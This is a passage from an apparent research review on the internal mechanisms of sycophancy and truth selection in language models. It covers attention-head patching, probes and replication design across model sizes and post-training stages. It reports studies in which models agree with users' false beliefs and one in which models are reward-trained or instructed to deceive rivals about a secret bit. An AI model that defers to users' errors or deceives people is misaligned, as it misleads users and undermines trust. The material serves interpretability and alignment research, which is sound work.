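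Patching single heads revealed opinion heads before layer 17, which mattered only when the user had stated an opinion, and answer-retrieval heads from layer 17 on, which mattered in both comparisons. Patching the four strongest opinion heads with activations from the run without an opinion reduced the rate at which the model followed the user from 100% to 13.5%. Ablating a single opinion head raised accuracy by up to 44% when the user stated a wrong opinion. It lowered accuracy by at most 6% when the user stated no opinion, presumably because the heads have other functions.

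The answer-retrieval heads carry whichever answer the model is about to give, including the user's wrong answer when the model gives in, so they do not select for truth. The opinion heads seem to carry something more like a pointer to what the user said. Copying a retrieval head's output from one trivia question into an unrelated one made the first question's answer much more likely in the second. Copying an opinion head's output had only about a fifth of that effect.

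### The same heads before and after post-training

The researchers repeated the patching on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. Because a base model has no settled convention about who "I" refers to, they replaced the user's opinion with the bare statement "The answer is (B)." They used the same wording for the instruct model but kept its chat template. The last two columns give the average normalised effect of the ten strongest heads.

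| Heads | In the top ten of both models | Correlation of effects | Slope, instruct on base | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early (opinion) | 7 | 0.68 | 1.33 | 0.051 | 0.116 |
| Late (answer retrieval) | 9 | 0.96 | 1.01 | 0.117 | 0.118 |

Both groups of heads exist in the base model. The late heads have almost the same effects in the base and instruct models, but the early heads' effects are more than twice as large in the instruct model. Some of that increase could come from selection, since the researchers picked the early heads that were strongest in the instruct model, and a few of those may have ranked high by chance. The slope of 1.33 avoids this problem, but noise in the base measurements would make it too low.

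Dividing each slope in the table by its correlation gives the ratio of the effects' spread after post-training to their spread before it. This ratio is 1.96 for the early heads and 1.05 for the late ones. The near doubling for the early heads suggests that most of the increase is real.

The late heads kept their share of the logit gap, but their absolute effects may have grown as the model became more confident overall. Each effect is measured as a share of the gap between two runs of the same model, so a general rise in confidence cancels out. If a head moves the logit difference by 0.6 out of a gap of 5 in the base model and by 1.2 out of a gap of 10 in the instruct model, its normalised effect is 0.12 in both. Reporting the effects in logits as well would show any such growth.

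Adding up the shares can also be misleading. Ten late heads with an average effect of 0.118 add up to 1.18, which is more than the whole gap, so either their effects overlap or other heads have opposing effects.

The researchers also limited the comparison to questions that both models answered correctly when the prompt contained no opinion. This excluded questions that the base model gets wrong, where a head that post-training had adapted to favor the true answer over a plausible wrong one would matter most. The comparison covers only one pair of models, which still differed in chat template.

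### Heads that respond to the user's error

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, looked for heads that respond to whether a claim is false. In each model, Pandey compared wrong with correct opinions from a user, and false with true statements that involved no user. For each comparison, Pandey scored a head's importance by the length of the difference between its average output vectors on false and true claims. This score doesn't measure whether the difference affects the answer, but it ranked heads much as patching did in models of up to 8 billion parameters.

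In twelve open models, 40% to 87% of the most important heads for one comparison were also among the most important for the other. When Pandey zeroed the shared heads in Gemma 2 2B, agreement with users' false beliefs rose from 28% to 81%, but accuracy in judging facts rose only from 69% to 70%.

This result seems to contradict the previous study, in which removing heads made a model less sycophantic, but the two studies selected heads differently. The previous study compared prompts with and without an opinion, which picks out heads that carry the opinion, so removing them weakens the user's influence. This study compared wrong opinions with correct ones, which picks out heads that respond to the error, and removing those weakens the model's resistance to the user.

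Pandey's heads are the better candidates for a truth selector. But if they selected true answers, removing them should also have made the model worse at judging facts without any pressure from a user, and in Gemma it did not. The heads may mainly serve to contradict users, like the false-information features in the crosscoder study. A model that said "yes" more often after losing these heads would also appear more sycophantic, so tests of this kind should report how often the model agrees with correct opinions as well as false ones.

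Pandey argues that the shared heads existed before post-training and that training strengthens them. In a base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the top 15 heads for the two comparisons had 7 in common, 10.5 times the number expected by chance. This supports the first claim but gives little support to the second, because the overlap reported for Qwen2.5-1.5B in the main results, 11 of 19 heads, is also about ten times chance. Overlap between two tasks within one model also doesn't show that the base model and its post-trained version use the same heads.

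Later rounds of training give better evidence about strength. Llama-3.1-70B and the newer Llama-3.3-70B have the same base weights but different post-training. Agreement with false beliefs fell from 39% in the older model to 3.5% in the newer one, while the number of shared heads changed little, from 57 to 51 of the top 72. Removing the sycophancy direction from the activations raised agreement by 10.5 percentage points in the older model and 27 in the newer one. The newer model had more room to rise, but its increase was also larger as a share of the maximum possible increase, at 28% compared with 17%.

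In another experiment, Pandey used DPO on 1,000 preference pairs to make two models less sycophantic. Mistral-7B's sycophancy rate fell from 28% to 2% and Gemma's from 52% to 28%. A probe trained on sycophancy detected false statements about as well afterwards as before. Its AUROC changed by less than 0.026, within the equivalence margin of 0.05 that Pandey had set in advance. Training on neutral pairs changed it by less than 0.002. So DPO changed how the models responded to false claims without noticeably changing how they represented them. Both models had already gone through post-training, so the experiment shows the effect of a further round rather than the first.

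Finding the same heads in two models doesn't prove that they do the same thing in both, because a head could keep its rank after post-training but carry different information. Pandey found a similar difference when examining agreement on contested opinions, which have no correct answer. Many of the same heads were important, but they wrote in a direction almost at right angles to the one for factual errors.

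### The layers where pressure takes effect

Kumarappan and Mujoo's experiment with three persuasive models also bears on when the base model settles its answer. They patched the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on multiple-choice humanities questions. Patching had no effect at layers 10 to 12, began to restore the correct answer at layer 14, and recovered 96.8% of the lost probability from layer 18 on. The layers where recovery begins are more informative than the late layers, where high recovery is expected because the copied vector already contains the clean run's answer. Patching attention and MLP outputs separately showed that the effect came from attention, with almost no contribution from the MLPs.

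Kumarappan and Mujoo compared the base models with their instruct versions on behaviour and on the layer where the logit lens first shows the wrong option ahead. They give these layers for three of their four model families. In Llama, the wrong option moved ahead at layers 17 to 18 in the base model and at layer 17 in the instruct version. In Mistral, it moved ahead at layers 18 to 20 in the base model and 18 to 19 in the instruct version. In Gemma, it moved ahead at layer 10 in both.

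The figure for Gemma is doubtful because the criterion requires a gap of only 0.03 over three consecutive layers, which a slight early bias toward one letter could meet. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* placed answer retrieval in the same Gemma instruct model after layer 27, with the logit lens still close to chance at that point. The two studies agree well for Llama and Mistral, but a matching layer shows only that the answer becomes visible at the same depth, and quite different heads could produce that match.

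The behavioural comparison is more useful. On questions that both versions of a model could answer, the base model gave in at least as often as the instruct model in 10 of 12 comparisons. When the arguments appeared as the model's own earlier messages, Qwen2.5-7B gave in on 92.0% of questions before post-training and 37.9% after. The exception was Mistral, whose base model resisted better on two of the three tests. Post-training therefore doesn't always make models more deferential, even though it strengthened Llama's opinion heads. Three arguments that end in a unanimous verdict also put much more pressure on a model than one sentence does. Llama gave in to them about 76% of the time both before and after post-training.

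### Turning up heads that track correct answers

If the base model already has heads that distinguish correct from false answers, amplifying those heads in its post-trained version should help. Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Truth Stays in the Family*. They gave models a passage, a question and either the right answer or a hallucinated one. They then trained a separate probe on each head to distinguish the two kinds of answer, and used the probe's accuracy as the head's truth score.

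These scores stay similar within a model family. Scores for language models correlated at about 0.77 to 0.98 with those for their descendants that also handle images. When the two models were tested on different data, the correlation in one family was still 0.51 to 0.64, compared with 0.04 to 0.08 for an unrelated model. The models in that family also had very similar attention weights. But the correlations cover the addition of image handling, not the training that turns a base model into an assistant. The scores also measure agreement with a supplied passage, and the probe reads them at the end of the answer, too late to influence which answer the model chooses.

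Choi and colleagues amplified heads in post-trained models using scores from the corresponding base models. On a test of identifying hallucinated answers, this raised accuracy from 38.89% to 48.47% for Vicuna-7B and from 34.90% to 37.35% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. All four figures are below the 50% expected from guessing.

The Vicuna results suggest that amplification changed how often the model gave each of the two verdicts. The published precision and recall imply that the amplified model gave the positive verdict on 69% of the answers that deserved it and 72% of those that did not, so it separated the two kinds of answer no better than chance. Its score improved because it lost a response pattern that had put it below chance.

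TruthfulQA supplies no passage, so it is closer to the question of how a model chooses a true answer. Amplifying heads by the base model's scores raised LLaMA2-7B-Chat's truthfulness from 56.40% to 56.91%, while using the chat model's own scores lowered it to 55.38%. Inference-time intervention, which shifts activations along truthful directions, reached 57.64%. These changes are small for methods meant to bring out what a model already represents, and a language model graded the answers. The results give little reason to think that a chat model has a strong truth signal that only needs amplifying.

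### When a truth signal works after the answer

A signal can also affect what a model does after it answers. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, studied whether models withdraw wrong answers. They asked three instruct models to name, for example, a politician born in New York City, and collected the wrong answers that the same model contradicted when asked separately about the person's birthplace or profession. They then put each wrong answer at the start of the model's reply and let the model continue. The models withdrew at most about a quarter of these answers, and in some cases fewer than 3%.

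Yang and Jia used ordinary trivia questions to compute a direction in the models' activations from incorrect to correct answers. They added or subtracted it only at the last token of the answer. Steering toward "incorrect" made the models withdraw more than 70% of all answers, while steering toward "correct" brought withdrawals close to zero.

But steering did not make the models better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. In one version of the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the researchers added the word "is" after the answer so that the model could not stop there. Steering toward "incorrect" then led it to withdraw 97% of the wrong answers, but about half of the answers it withdrew were correct. Without steering, adding "is" raised the share of wrong answers withdrawn from 26% to 57% on the same questions, though it did not help on a second set. The model's failure to withdraw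 answers was therefore partly due to its tendency to end the sentence after answering.

Without steering, the signal followed the model's behaviour more closely than the facts. Probes rated wrong answers as correct when the model went on to stand by them, even though the model rejected the same answers when asked a separate question. This differs from Pandey's account of sycophancy, in which the model registers the error and agrees anyway.

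SFT on examples of appropriate withdrawals improved the models' decisions about when to withdraw answers to similar questions. Yang and Jia attribute this to a signal that matched the facts better, and the original direction still influenced withdrawals after training. Training may therefore improve an existing signal's accuracy as well as its influence on the output. The experiment started with instruct models, so it cannot show whether earlier post-training connected the signal to withdrawal.

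### Stronger heads or new ones

So far the evidence favours a change in the strength of existing heads. It comes mainly from comparing the two Llama-3.1-8B models, where nine of the ten strongest late heads were the same and kept their share of the decision. Three of the ten early heads differed, but without repeated measurements on a single model, it is unclear whether those three are new or swapped ranks with others of similar strength. The heads that clearly grew stronger carry the user's opinion. They would raise the truth margin when the user is right and lower it when the user is wrong, which is the pattern for compliance.

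None of these experiments patched both models on questions where the base model knows the fact but prefers the distractor, which is where a truth selector from post-training would matter most. Such a test should measure effects in logits as well as in shares. It should also cover the connections between heads, since a new connection between two old heads could leave the list of important heads unchanged. Path patching tests these connections by copying a head's output only along its route to one later component. Pandey used it to compare tasks within Gemma 2 2B and within Phi-4, and it could also be used to compare a base model with its post-trained version.

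## Repeating the test across model sizes, families and training stages

Most of the evidence on individual heads comes from the base and instruct versions of one model, Llama-3.1-8B. The findings may hold for post-training in general, or they may depend on Meta's recipe, the model's size or the choice of questions. Repeating the test on other models can separate these possibilities, but researchers first have to decide what would count as the same mechanism in a model with different heads and neurons.

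### What can correspond between two models

Post-training starts from the base model's weights, so head 14 in layer 17 of an instruct model is the same head as in its base model, with somewhat altered weights. Models that started from separate random weights have no such correspondence. Head numbers are arbitrary, because swapping two heads in a layer together with all their weights leaves the output unchanged. The axes of the residual stream are almost as arbitrary. Different sizes of one family usually have the same problem. For example, the residual streams of Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B have 4,096 and 8,192 entries. Choi and colleagues' truth scores for heads carried over within a family but hardly at all to an unrelated model.

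For unrelated models, "the same mechanism" has to mean something looser, such as a similarity in function, response to intervention or depth. Both models may have a part that raises the truth margin on the same matched pairs. Removing either part may lower the margin by a similar amount, while removing a control part does not. The two parts may also sit at the same relative depth, such as layer 16 of 32 and layer 40 of 80, but this is weak evidence because many processes take place halfway through a network.

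A direction may also transfer from one model to the other through a fitted map. Suppose a researcher runs models A and B on the same text and fits a matrix *W* so that *h*(B) ≈ *W h*(A). A steering direction *d* from A then becomes *W d* in B. A probe *p* from B becomes *W*ᵀ*p* in A, because *p* · (*W h*) = (*W*ᵀ*p*) · *h*. The text used to fit *W* should be unrelated to the truth test, because a flexible map fitted to true and false statements could match the two models' labels even if their mechanisms differed.

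| Comparison | Base model and its post-trained version | Other sizes and families |
|---|---|---|
| Same head or neuron, by number | Yes | No |
| Change in weights | Yes | No |
| Copying activations or directions directly | Yes, with donor controls | No |
| Direction carried over by a fitted map | Yes, but often unnecessary | Yes |
| Relative depth | Yes | Yes, as weak evidence |
| Effect of removing a part on the truth margin | Yes | Yes |

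It makes sense to compare components within each pair of base and post-trained models, then compare the results across pairs. For example, a researcher can test whether, in every family, post-training makes the truth margin depend more on a small set of heads, without matching a Llama head to a Qwen head.

### A design with several sizes and stages

A reasonable minimum is several families from different developers, with at least three sizes in each and both base and post-trained versions. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, asks for more: at least five sizes spanning a factor of 100, with the same data and recipe at every size. Canale also gives a formula for the precision of a trend. If *m* sizes are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale over *R* powers of ten, the 95% interval for the slope extends on either side by

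*t*σ/√*S*, where *S* = (*R* ln 10)² *m*(*m* + 1)/(12(*m* − 1)).

Here σ is the scatter of the sizes around the line and *t* is the critical value of Student's distribution with *m* − 2 degrees of freedom. For *R* = 2, five sizes give 0.87σ and three give 3.9σ. Three sizes can show whether an effect is present at each of them, but they give very little information about how it grows. Four families with three sizes each would reduce the figure to about 0.36σ, if one could assume the same slope and scatter in all of them.

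Comparing a base model with its instruct version tests many changes at once, including SFT, preference training, often reinforcement learning, examples of refusal, a chat template and perhaps new facts. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) acknowledge this limitation in *Is Capability a Liability?*, which compares base and instruct versions of Llama-3.1 at 70B and 405B. The models forecast simulated epidemics that grew exponentially and then declined. At the longest horizon, post-training increased the forecast error at least tenfold on 41% of the series at 70B and on 63% at 405B. The study measured only outputs, but an internal effect of post-training could depend on size in the same way, and testing one size would miss this.

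Open checkpoints after SFT, DPO and RLVR help researchers separate the changes made at each stage. If removing a component begins to lower the truth margin only after DPO, researchers can check whether the model's choices also improved at that stage. Matching timing is weak evidence by itself, because confident errors rose at every stage of Tülu 3, so a component involved in sharpening could show the same timing. The stages also differ in both data and method. Researchers could control for the data by continuing SFT on only the preferred answers from the DPO pairs, for the same number of steps. A change that appears after DPO but not in this control probably comes from the comparison with rejected answers.

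The two series of staged checkpoints discussed so far, Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, use versions of the same recipe, so agreement between them is weak evidence about other kinds of post-training. Researchers may have to combine staged tests on these models with simpler comparisons of base and instruct versions of other models, or run the post-training stages on another base model themselves.

Every model should receive the same questions, once as plain text and once inside the chat template. The researcher should develop the method on one family and then run it on the others without changing the questions, the controls, the share of heads to remove or the smallest effect that counts. The researcher should choose layers by a rule, such as using the layer where the probe does best on a separate set of questions, rather than by a fixed number. A rule set in advance should also exclude models that know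 too few of the facts, so that nobody can drop a model size later because of its results.

### A difference that did not reappear

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) reports a large internal difference between models trained with reinforcement learning to deceive rivals and models without that training whose system prompt told them to do so. The difference did not reappear in other models once the two methods produced matching behaviour. In this experiment, the system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report it correctly to a user who claims to be an ally and report the opposite to a rival.

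Jayabahu fitted a probe for the true bit to the activations just before the answer, using only conversations with allies, and tested it on conversations with rivals. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's AUROC was 0.000 after reward training, but 0.985 to 0.998 in the instructed version. Copying activations from an ally conversation into the middle layers of a rival one flipped the answer on 99% to 100% of trials after reward training, but on only 50.5% to 61% in the instructed version. Both results held across several runs. Taken alone, these results suggest that training a model to deceive changes its internals in a way that instructions don't.

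But the two versions also behaved differently. The reward-trained model deceived rivals every time, while the instructed one did so on 73.5% of trials and answered allies correctly on only 90.2%. Jayabahu therefore looked for pairs in which both versions told allies the truth and deceived rivals on every trial, and found eight, three from Gemma-2-9B, three from Qwen2.5-14B and two from Qwen2.5-32B. Some measures covered only some of these pairs.

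| Measure | Result in the matched pairs |
|---|---|
| Probe just before the answer | AUROC of 0.000 for both versions in all eight pairs |
| Share of answers flipped by patching | 0.955 to 1.000 in both versions |
| Layers where patching takes effect | Same range and equally abrupt (Gemma only) |
| Removing the truth direction | No difference, but the bit remained readable |
| Steering at low strength | No effect on either version |
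| Probe three tokens earlier | AUROC higher after reward training, by 0.12 on average |

The difference did not reappear on five of the six measures. Two of these, removing the direction and steering, could not have separated the versions, because the removal left the information in place and the steering changed nothing. Only the other three are informative, and one of them comes from a single model. On the sixth measure, all eight pairs differed in the same direction, with a 95% interval of 0.04 to 0.20. This difference was the opposite of what one would expect if reward training had hidden the truth.

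Jayabahu says this result fails to reproduce the difference but does not show that the two versions are equivalent. No Llama pair met the matching criterion, so the comparison changed the model family as well as the behaviour, and the original difference could still be specific to Llama. But the Llama training runs suggest that behaviour caused the difference. In all three runs, the probe's AUROC stayed at 1.000 until the model deceived rivals on at least 90% of trials, and collapsed only as deception became nearly universal. An instructed model that deceives 73.5% of the time therefore gives about the same probe result as a reward-trained model would at that rate, although the two may still have differed in how accurately they answered allies.

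Matching on the rate of deception alone is not enough. An instructed Mistral-7B deceived every rival and still had an AUROC of 0.970, but it answered allies correctly only 53% of the time, so it was not really distinguishing allies from rivals.

The experiment compares reward training with instructions, but comparing a base model with its post-trained version raises the same problem. The two versions usually differ in accuracy and confidence, and either difference can change a probe reading or a patching effect. A researcher can choose questions on which both versions have similar truth margins under one wording, then compare the internals under another wording to avoid regression to the mean. Any internal differences that remain are harder to attribute to differences in behaviour.

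### Why the probe reversed

An AUROC of 0.000 means that the probe ranked every pair of conversations with rivals in the wrong order, which it could not do without information about the true bit. Jayabahu attributes this to what the paper calls perfect aliasing. In conversations with allies, the true bit always matches the answer that the task requires, so a probe fitted there may be detecting either. In conversations with rivals the two are always opposite, so the probe's AUROC for the truth and its AUROC for the required answer must add up to one.

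Fitting the probe to conversations with both allies and rivals separates the two labels. In a reward-trained Gemma-2-9B that deceived every rival, a probe fitted only to ally conversations averaged 0.006 at the final layer, while one fitted to both kinds reached 1.000. The second probe had about twice as many examples, and because the bit was in the prompt, it may only be decoding a copy of the prompt. The result still shows that the truth remained decodable.

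The same ambiguity arises whenever researchers fit a probe for a truth selector only to questions the model answers correctly, because the true answer is then also the answer the model is about to give. Goel and colleagues' "correct answer" feature has this problem. The fitting data should include questions the model answers wrongly even though it knows the true answer.

Comparisons between training stages can also mislead if a new probe is trained for each stage. Jayabahu tested 14 versions of the instruction to deceive on an instructed Llama-3.1-8B, without changing its weights. New probes trained for each version had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single frozen probe from a reference prompt stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. For one version, the new probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986, although both were perfect on held-out ally conversations. If the versions had been training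 checkpoints, the new probe's score would have looked as if training had reversed the truth signal.

Frozen probes can also mislead. When Gemma had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers, a probe frozen from the original task fell to 0.282, while a new probe reached 1.000. Researchers should therefore report results from both frozen and new probes at every stage. They should also define token positions by landmarks, such as the end of the question, because the third token from the end is part of a long header in Llama's chat template but part of something else in Gemma's.

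### Heads that did not carry over to Llama

*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu et al., 2024) examined prompts that contradict a known fact, such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can recall Apple or copy Google. In GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B, a few attention heads largely determined the answer by attending to the false word and making it less likely. Multiplying two GPT-2 heads' attention to that word by five raised the share of true answers from 4% to about 50%. These heads look like a small mechanism for selecting true answers, although neither model had any post-training.

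Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated Ortu and colleagues' work and extended it to the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. They first corrected the dataset, which was meant to include only facts that each model knew. GPT-2 had ranked the true answer first on only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts. On the corrected dataset, the intervention on GPT-2 still raised the share of true answers from 5% to 46%.

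The two answers competed in Llama much as they did in Pythia, with information about the false answer at the position of the false word and information about the true answer at the end of the preceding phrase. The specialised heads mostly did not carry over. One head clearly favoured the false answer, but support for the true answer was spread over many heads. Switching off that head, or strengthening the two heads that most favoured the true answer, raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%.

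This may not mean that Llama lacks such heads, because Dotsinski and colleagues chose them with the logit lens, which works poorly when late layers contribute much of the final logits. In Llama, the lens showed practically nothing for either answer in the first 15 layers, and the final layer alone supplied about half of both answers' logits. The lens also misses heads that act by changing what later heads do. Dotsinski and colleagues leave open whether the mechanism is more spread out in Llama or the lens picked the wrong heads. Patching did find influential heads, the opinion heads, in the instruct version of this model, so patching is worth trying before concluding that Llama has no factual heads.

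A second replication casts doubt on whether the heads suppress falsehoods even in the original models. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, replaced the false statement in the prompt with the true one. Heads that suppress falsehoods should then have had nothing to suppress, but strengthening them tenfold reduced true answers to less than 70% in both GPT-2 and Pythia. The heads apparently discourage copying of any kind, which favours the truth only when the text to be copied is false. Any proposed mechanism for selecting true answers should also be tested with true statements in the prompt.

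Both replications also found that many prompts contained the true answer, since a name like "Honda Aviator" includes its maker. According to Campregher and colleagues, this was true of 62% of the GPT-2 prompts but only 29% of the Pythia prompts. The two sets differed because each was meant to contain facts that its own model could recall, and a larger model can recall harder ones. With the heads strengthened tenfold, GPT-2 gave the true answer on 71% of the prompts that contained it and on 23% of the others. Comparing model sizes on such sets therefore mixes the effect of the model with the effect of the questions. A multi-size study should report results for the facts that all its models can recall, as well as for each model's own set.

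Averaging over topics can also hide a head's effect. One Pythia head favoured the false answer on questions about places and the true answer on questions about languages, so its average effect was close to zero.

### An effect that depends on size

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested whether models plan a rhyme before writing the line that ends with it. This is far from truth selection, but the study covers a range of model sizes that work on truth selection lacks. The models completed couplets whose first line ended in a word such as "fright". Ma and Rui replaced activations at that word, and separately at the line break after it, with activations from a prompt that ended in "fear". They then counted how often the second line rhymed with "fear". The results for the Qwen3 family are below, with 95% intervals in brackets.

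| Size | Last word, best single layer | Last word, all layers | Line break, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | No clear effect | 1% (0–5) | 7% (3–14) |
| 1.7B | No clear effect | 15% (9–23) | 2% (1–7) |
| 4B | 48% (25–72) | 42% (33–52) | 7% (3–14) |
| 8B | 54% (35–72) | 53% (43–62) | 2% (1–7) |
| 14B | 73% (46–97) | 63% (53–72) | 7% (3–14) |
| 32B | 74% (55–93) | 76% (67–83) | 1% (0–5) |

When Ma and Rui patched one layer at a time, the effect at the last word appeared only in models with at least 4B parameters. A study limited to the two smallest models would have missed it. But when they patched all the layers together, the 1.7B model also responded, so the apparent threshold depends partly on the method. The threshold may also reflect ability, since a model that seldom rhymes cannot switch to another rhyme. A truth selector could show a similar threshold if small models have learned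 too few of the facts.

By contrast, single-layer patching at the line break had little or no effect at any Qwen3 size. The upper ends of the intervals were at most 21%, so the experiment could have missed an effect on up to a fifth of the completions. The positive result at the last word shows that the method can detect an effect in the larger models.

Of the 14 models from three families, only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break, with a peak of 63%. Testing only the 1B, 4B and 12B Gemma models would have missed the effect. Probes could decode the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest model of every family, but patching showed that the Qwen and Llama models did not use that information.

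The intervals rest on only five pairs of words. If the line break mattered for 30% of such pairs, a sample of five would include none of them 17% of the time. For Gemma's 4B and 12B models, resampling the five pairs gave an interval from 0 to 0, but this doesn't bound the effect, because all five values were zero and resampling them can only produce zeros.

### A rule fixed before the second family

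Researchers who decide only after seeing the results whether a second model family "shows the same thing" can easily find what they hoped to find. Canale registered a rule for this decision in advance, in a study of how much training it takes to correct models' false answers as the models grow. Canale gave each of seven Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5B to 72B parameters, a small trainable add-on. The models were then trained on some categories of TruthfulQA until they chose the false one of two answers on no more than 10% of questions from other categories. If the computation this takes is proportional to *N*ᵅ, where *N* is the number of parameters, α = 1 means that it grows in proportion to model size.

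The rule classifies each result by the whole confidence interval for α, after a correction for running several tests. Scaling helps if the interval lies below 0.9, hurts if it lies above 1.1, and does neither if it lies entirely between these values. Any other result is undetermined. The estimates were −0.05 for false answers and 0.48 for risky stated preferences, such as seeking power, and scaling helped in both cases. The estimate for sycophancy was 0.89, but the result was undetermined because the interval extended above 0.9.

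Canale then obtained the same verdicts for false answers and risky preferences on five Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 14B, though the verdict on preferences depended on the smallest model. A replication on another developer's models would be more independent. The trend for false answers became much weaker when the target was set relative to each model's starting error instead of at a fixed 10%. True and false answers in TruthfulQA differ in style, so some of the training may have taught the models to recognise that difference. The study measured the effort needed to correct a model, not what changed inside it.

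A rule of the same form could still be used to test for a truth selector. Before testing the second model family, a researcher could require that removing the part lower the truth margin by at least 0.2 more than removing a control part, in the post-trained model but not in the base model. The result would count as a replication if the interval for this difference were entirely above 0.2 in the post-trained model and entirely below 0.2 in the base model. If either interval included 0.2, the result would be undetermined.

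## What a negative result can and cannot establish

If a researcher follows every step so far and finds no part that passes, post-training may have built no truth selector, or it may have built one that the search missed. The result favours the first explanation more strongly when the tests could exclude smaller effects and when the search was more likely to find a real selector, both of which researchers can estimate.

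### An effect smaller than we care about

Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, counted 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect". Almost all based the claim on a test that had failed to reach significance. Such a result means only that the data would be unsurprising if the true effect were zero, and with few data, they might be just as unsurprising if the effect were large. *Making 'null effects' informative* points out that no statistical procedure can confirm that an effect is exactly zero. However, an equivalence test can show that the effect is smaller than a bound.

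The usual version consists of two one-sided tests. If *M* is the average effect over *N* items, SD its standard deviation and Δ the bound, the researcher computes

(*M* + Δ)/(SD/√*N*) and (*M* − Δ)/(SD/√*N*),

and concludes that the effect is negligible if the first is significantly above zero and the second significantly below it. At the 5% level, this is the same as asking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −Δ and Δ.

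Suppose a researcher removes a candidate part from the post-trained model, then restores it and removes a control part instead. For each of 400 question pairs, the researcher records how much more the truth margin falls without the candidate than without the control. If these differences have a standard deviation of 1.0, the standard error of their average is 1/√400, or 0.05, and the 90% interval extends about 0.08 on either side of the average. The researcher has fixed a bound of 0.2 in advance. The table shows four possible results.

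| Question pairs | Average extra fall | 90% interval | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.03 | −0.05 to 0.11 | −0.07 to 0.13 | Smaller than the bound |
| 400 | 0.11 | 0.03 to 0.19 | 0.01 to 0.21 | Above zero, but smaller than the bound |
| 400 | 0.30 | 0.22 to 0.38 | 0.20 to 0.40 | Above the bound |
| 40 | 0.03 | −0.24 to 0.30 | −0.29 to 0.35 | Undetermined |

An average effect of 0.03 is not statistically significant with either 40 or 400 pairs, but only the larger sample supports the claim that the part does nothing important.

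A change of 0.2 in the truth margin multiplies the odds of the correct answer against its distractor by 1.22, turning an even split into 55 to 45. Whether that is negligible depends on what the part is supposed to explain. If post-training raised the margin by only 0.25, a part responsible for most of the gain could count as negligible under a bound of 0.2. Lakens suggests that researchers without a better guide set the bound at the smallest effect their sample can detect. This is practical, but it bases the bound on the sample size instead of the claim being tested. With a standard deviation of 1.0, a study needs about 215 pairs for an 80% chance of excluding effects of 0.2, and about 860 for effects of 0.1.

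The standard error of 0.05 also assumes that the pairs are independent. When each pair of names appears twice with the roles exchanged, the two results may be correlated. In the worst case, 400 pairs are only as informative as 200, and the interval widens to about ±0.12. Averaging can also hide a large effect on a few questions. A part that moves the margin by 1.0 on one question in ten has an average effect of 0.10, which would be judged negligible. A separate test is therefore worth running on the questions where the base model has learned the fact but scores the distractor higher.

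Recent work on language models includes negative results that limit how large an effect could be and others that leave the question open. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) tested whether a position effect distorted a sycophancy benchmark. It used 196 items for Qwen3-4B's free-form answers, enough to confine the effect to ±4.5 percentage points. The item pool for the same model's multiple-choice answers was smaller, and the result was inconclusive. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) set a band of ±0.4 standard deviations before one experiment, and the resulting interval, −0.334 to 0.139, fell inside it. In another experiment the interval was too wide for its band, so the study drew no conclusion about whether there was an effect.

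Some published null results report enough information to calculate a bound on the effect. When Vaddi and Vaddi silenced their selected neurons, the error rate rose by 0.19 percentage points (p = 0.316). If the test statistic was roughly normal, the standard error was also about 0.19, and the 90% interval runs from −0.1 to 0.5 percentage points. Those neurons therefore had very little influence on errors in that task, which is a stronger conclusion than "not significant".

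### How far a null should move belief

An equivalence test bounds the effect of a part that the researcher has actually removed. A search that returns no candidates has not bounded anything by itself. Its value depends on its power, the probability *w* that it would have found a selector if there was one. If *p* is the probability of a selector before the search and α the false-positive rate, the probability after a null is

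*p*(1 − *w*) / [*p*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − α)].

Suppose the odds that a selector exists are even before the search, and the search has a false-positive rate of 5%. If the search would find a real selector 80% of the time, a null result lowers the probability that one exists from 50% to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.95), or 17%. If it would find one only 30% of the time, a null result lowers the probability only to 0.7/(0.7 + 0.95), or 42%. A positive result from this weaker search would be much more informative, because it is six times as likely with a selector as without one, and would raise the probability from 50% to 86%.

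Several weak negative results can add up if the searches are independent. Five such searches with 30% power that all found nothing would lower the probability of a selector to 18%, about as far as one null result from a search with 80% power. Searches that share a limitation are not independent. For example, five methods that all read layer 12 at the end of the question will all miss a selector that acts in layer 25.

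### What nulls in many models can bound

Suppose the search finds nothing in any of *n* independent models. If a share *s* of all such models had a selector and the search never missed one, the probability of this result would be (1 − *s*)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% gives the 95% upper bound

*s* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

If none of 12 models shows the mechanism, the 95% upper bound on the share of such models that have it is 22%. The 12 models may come from only four families, with the same developer, data and training recipe within each. If only the families count as independent, the bound rises to 53%.

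The shortcut 3/*n* is too rough for samples this small, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it only for samples larger than 30. The number of independent units can also be much smaller than the number of trials. In an informal experiment, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct failed a strict test of noticing a concept inserted into its activations on all 400 trials. If the trials were independent, its success rate would be below 0.7%. But the trials covered only two concepts, and if concepts are the independent units, the model might still pass the test on up to 78% of concepts.

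These bounds weaken further if the search misses some selectors, because each bound must be divided by the search's power, the share of existing selectors it finds. For 12 models, the bound rises from 22% to 28% at 80% power and to 74% at 30% power. For four families at 30% power, the result exceeds 100%, so there is no bound.

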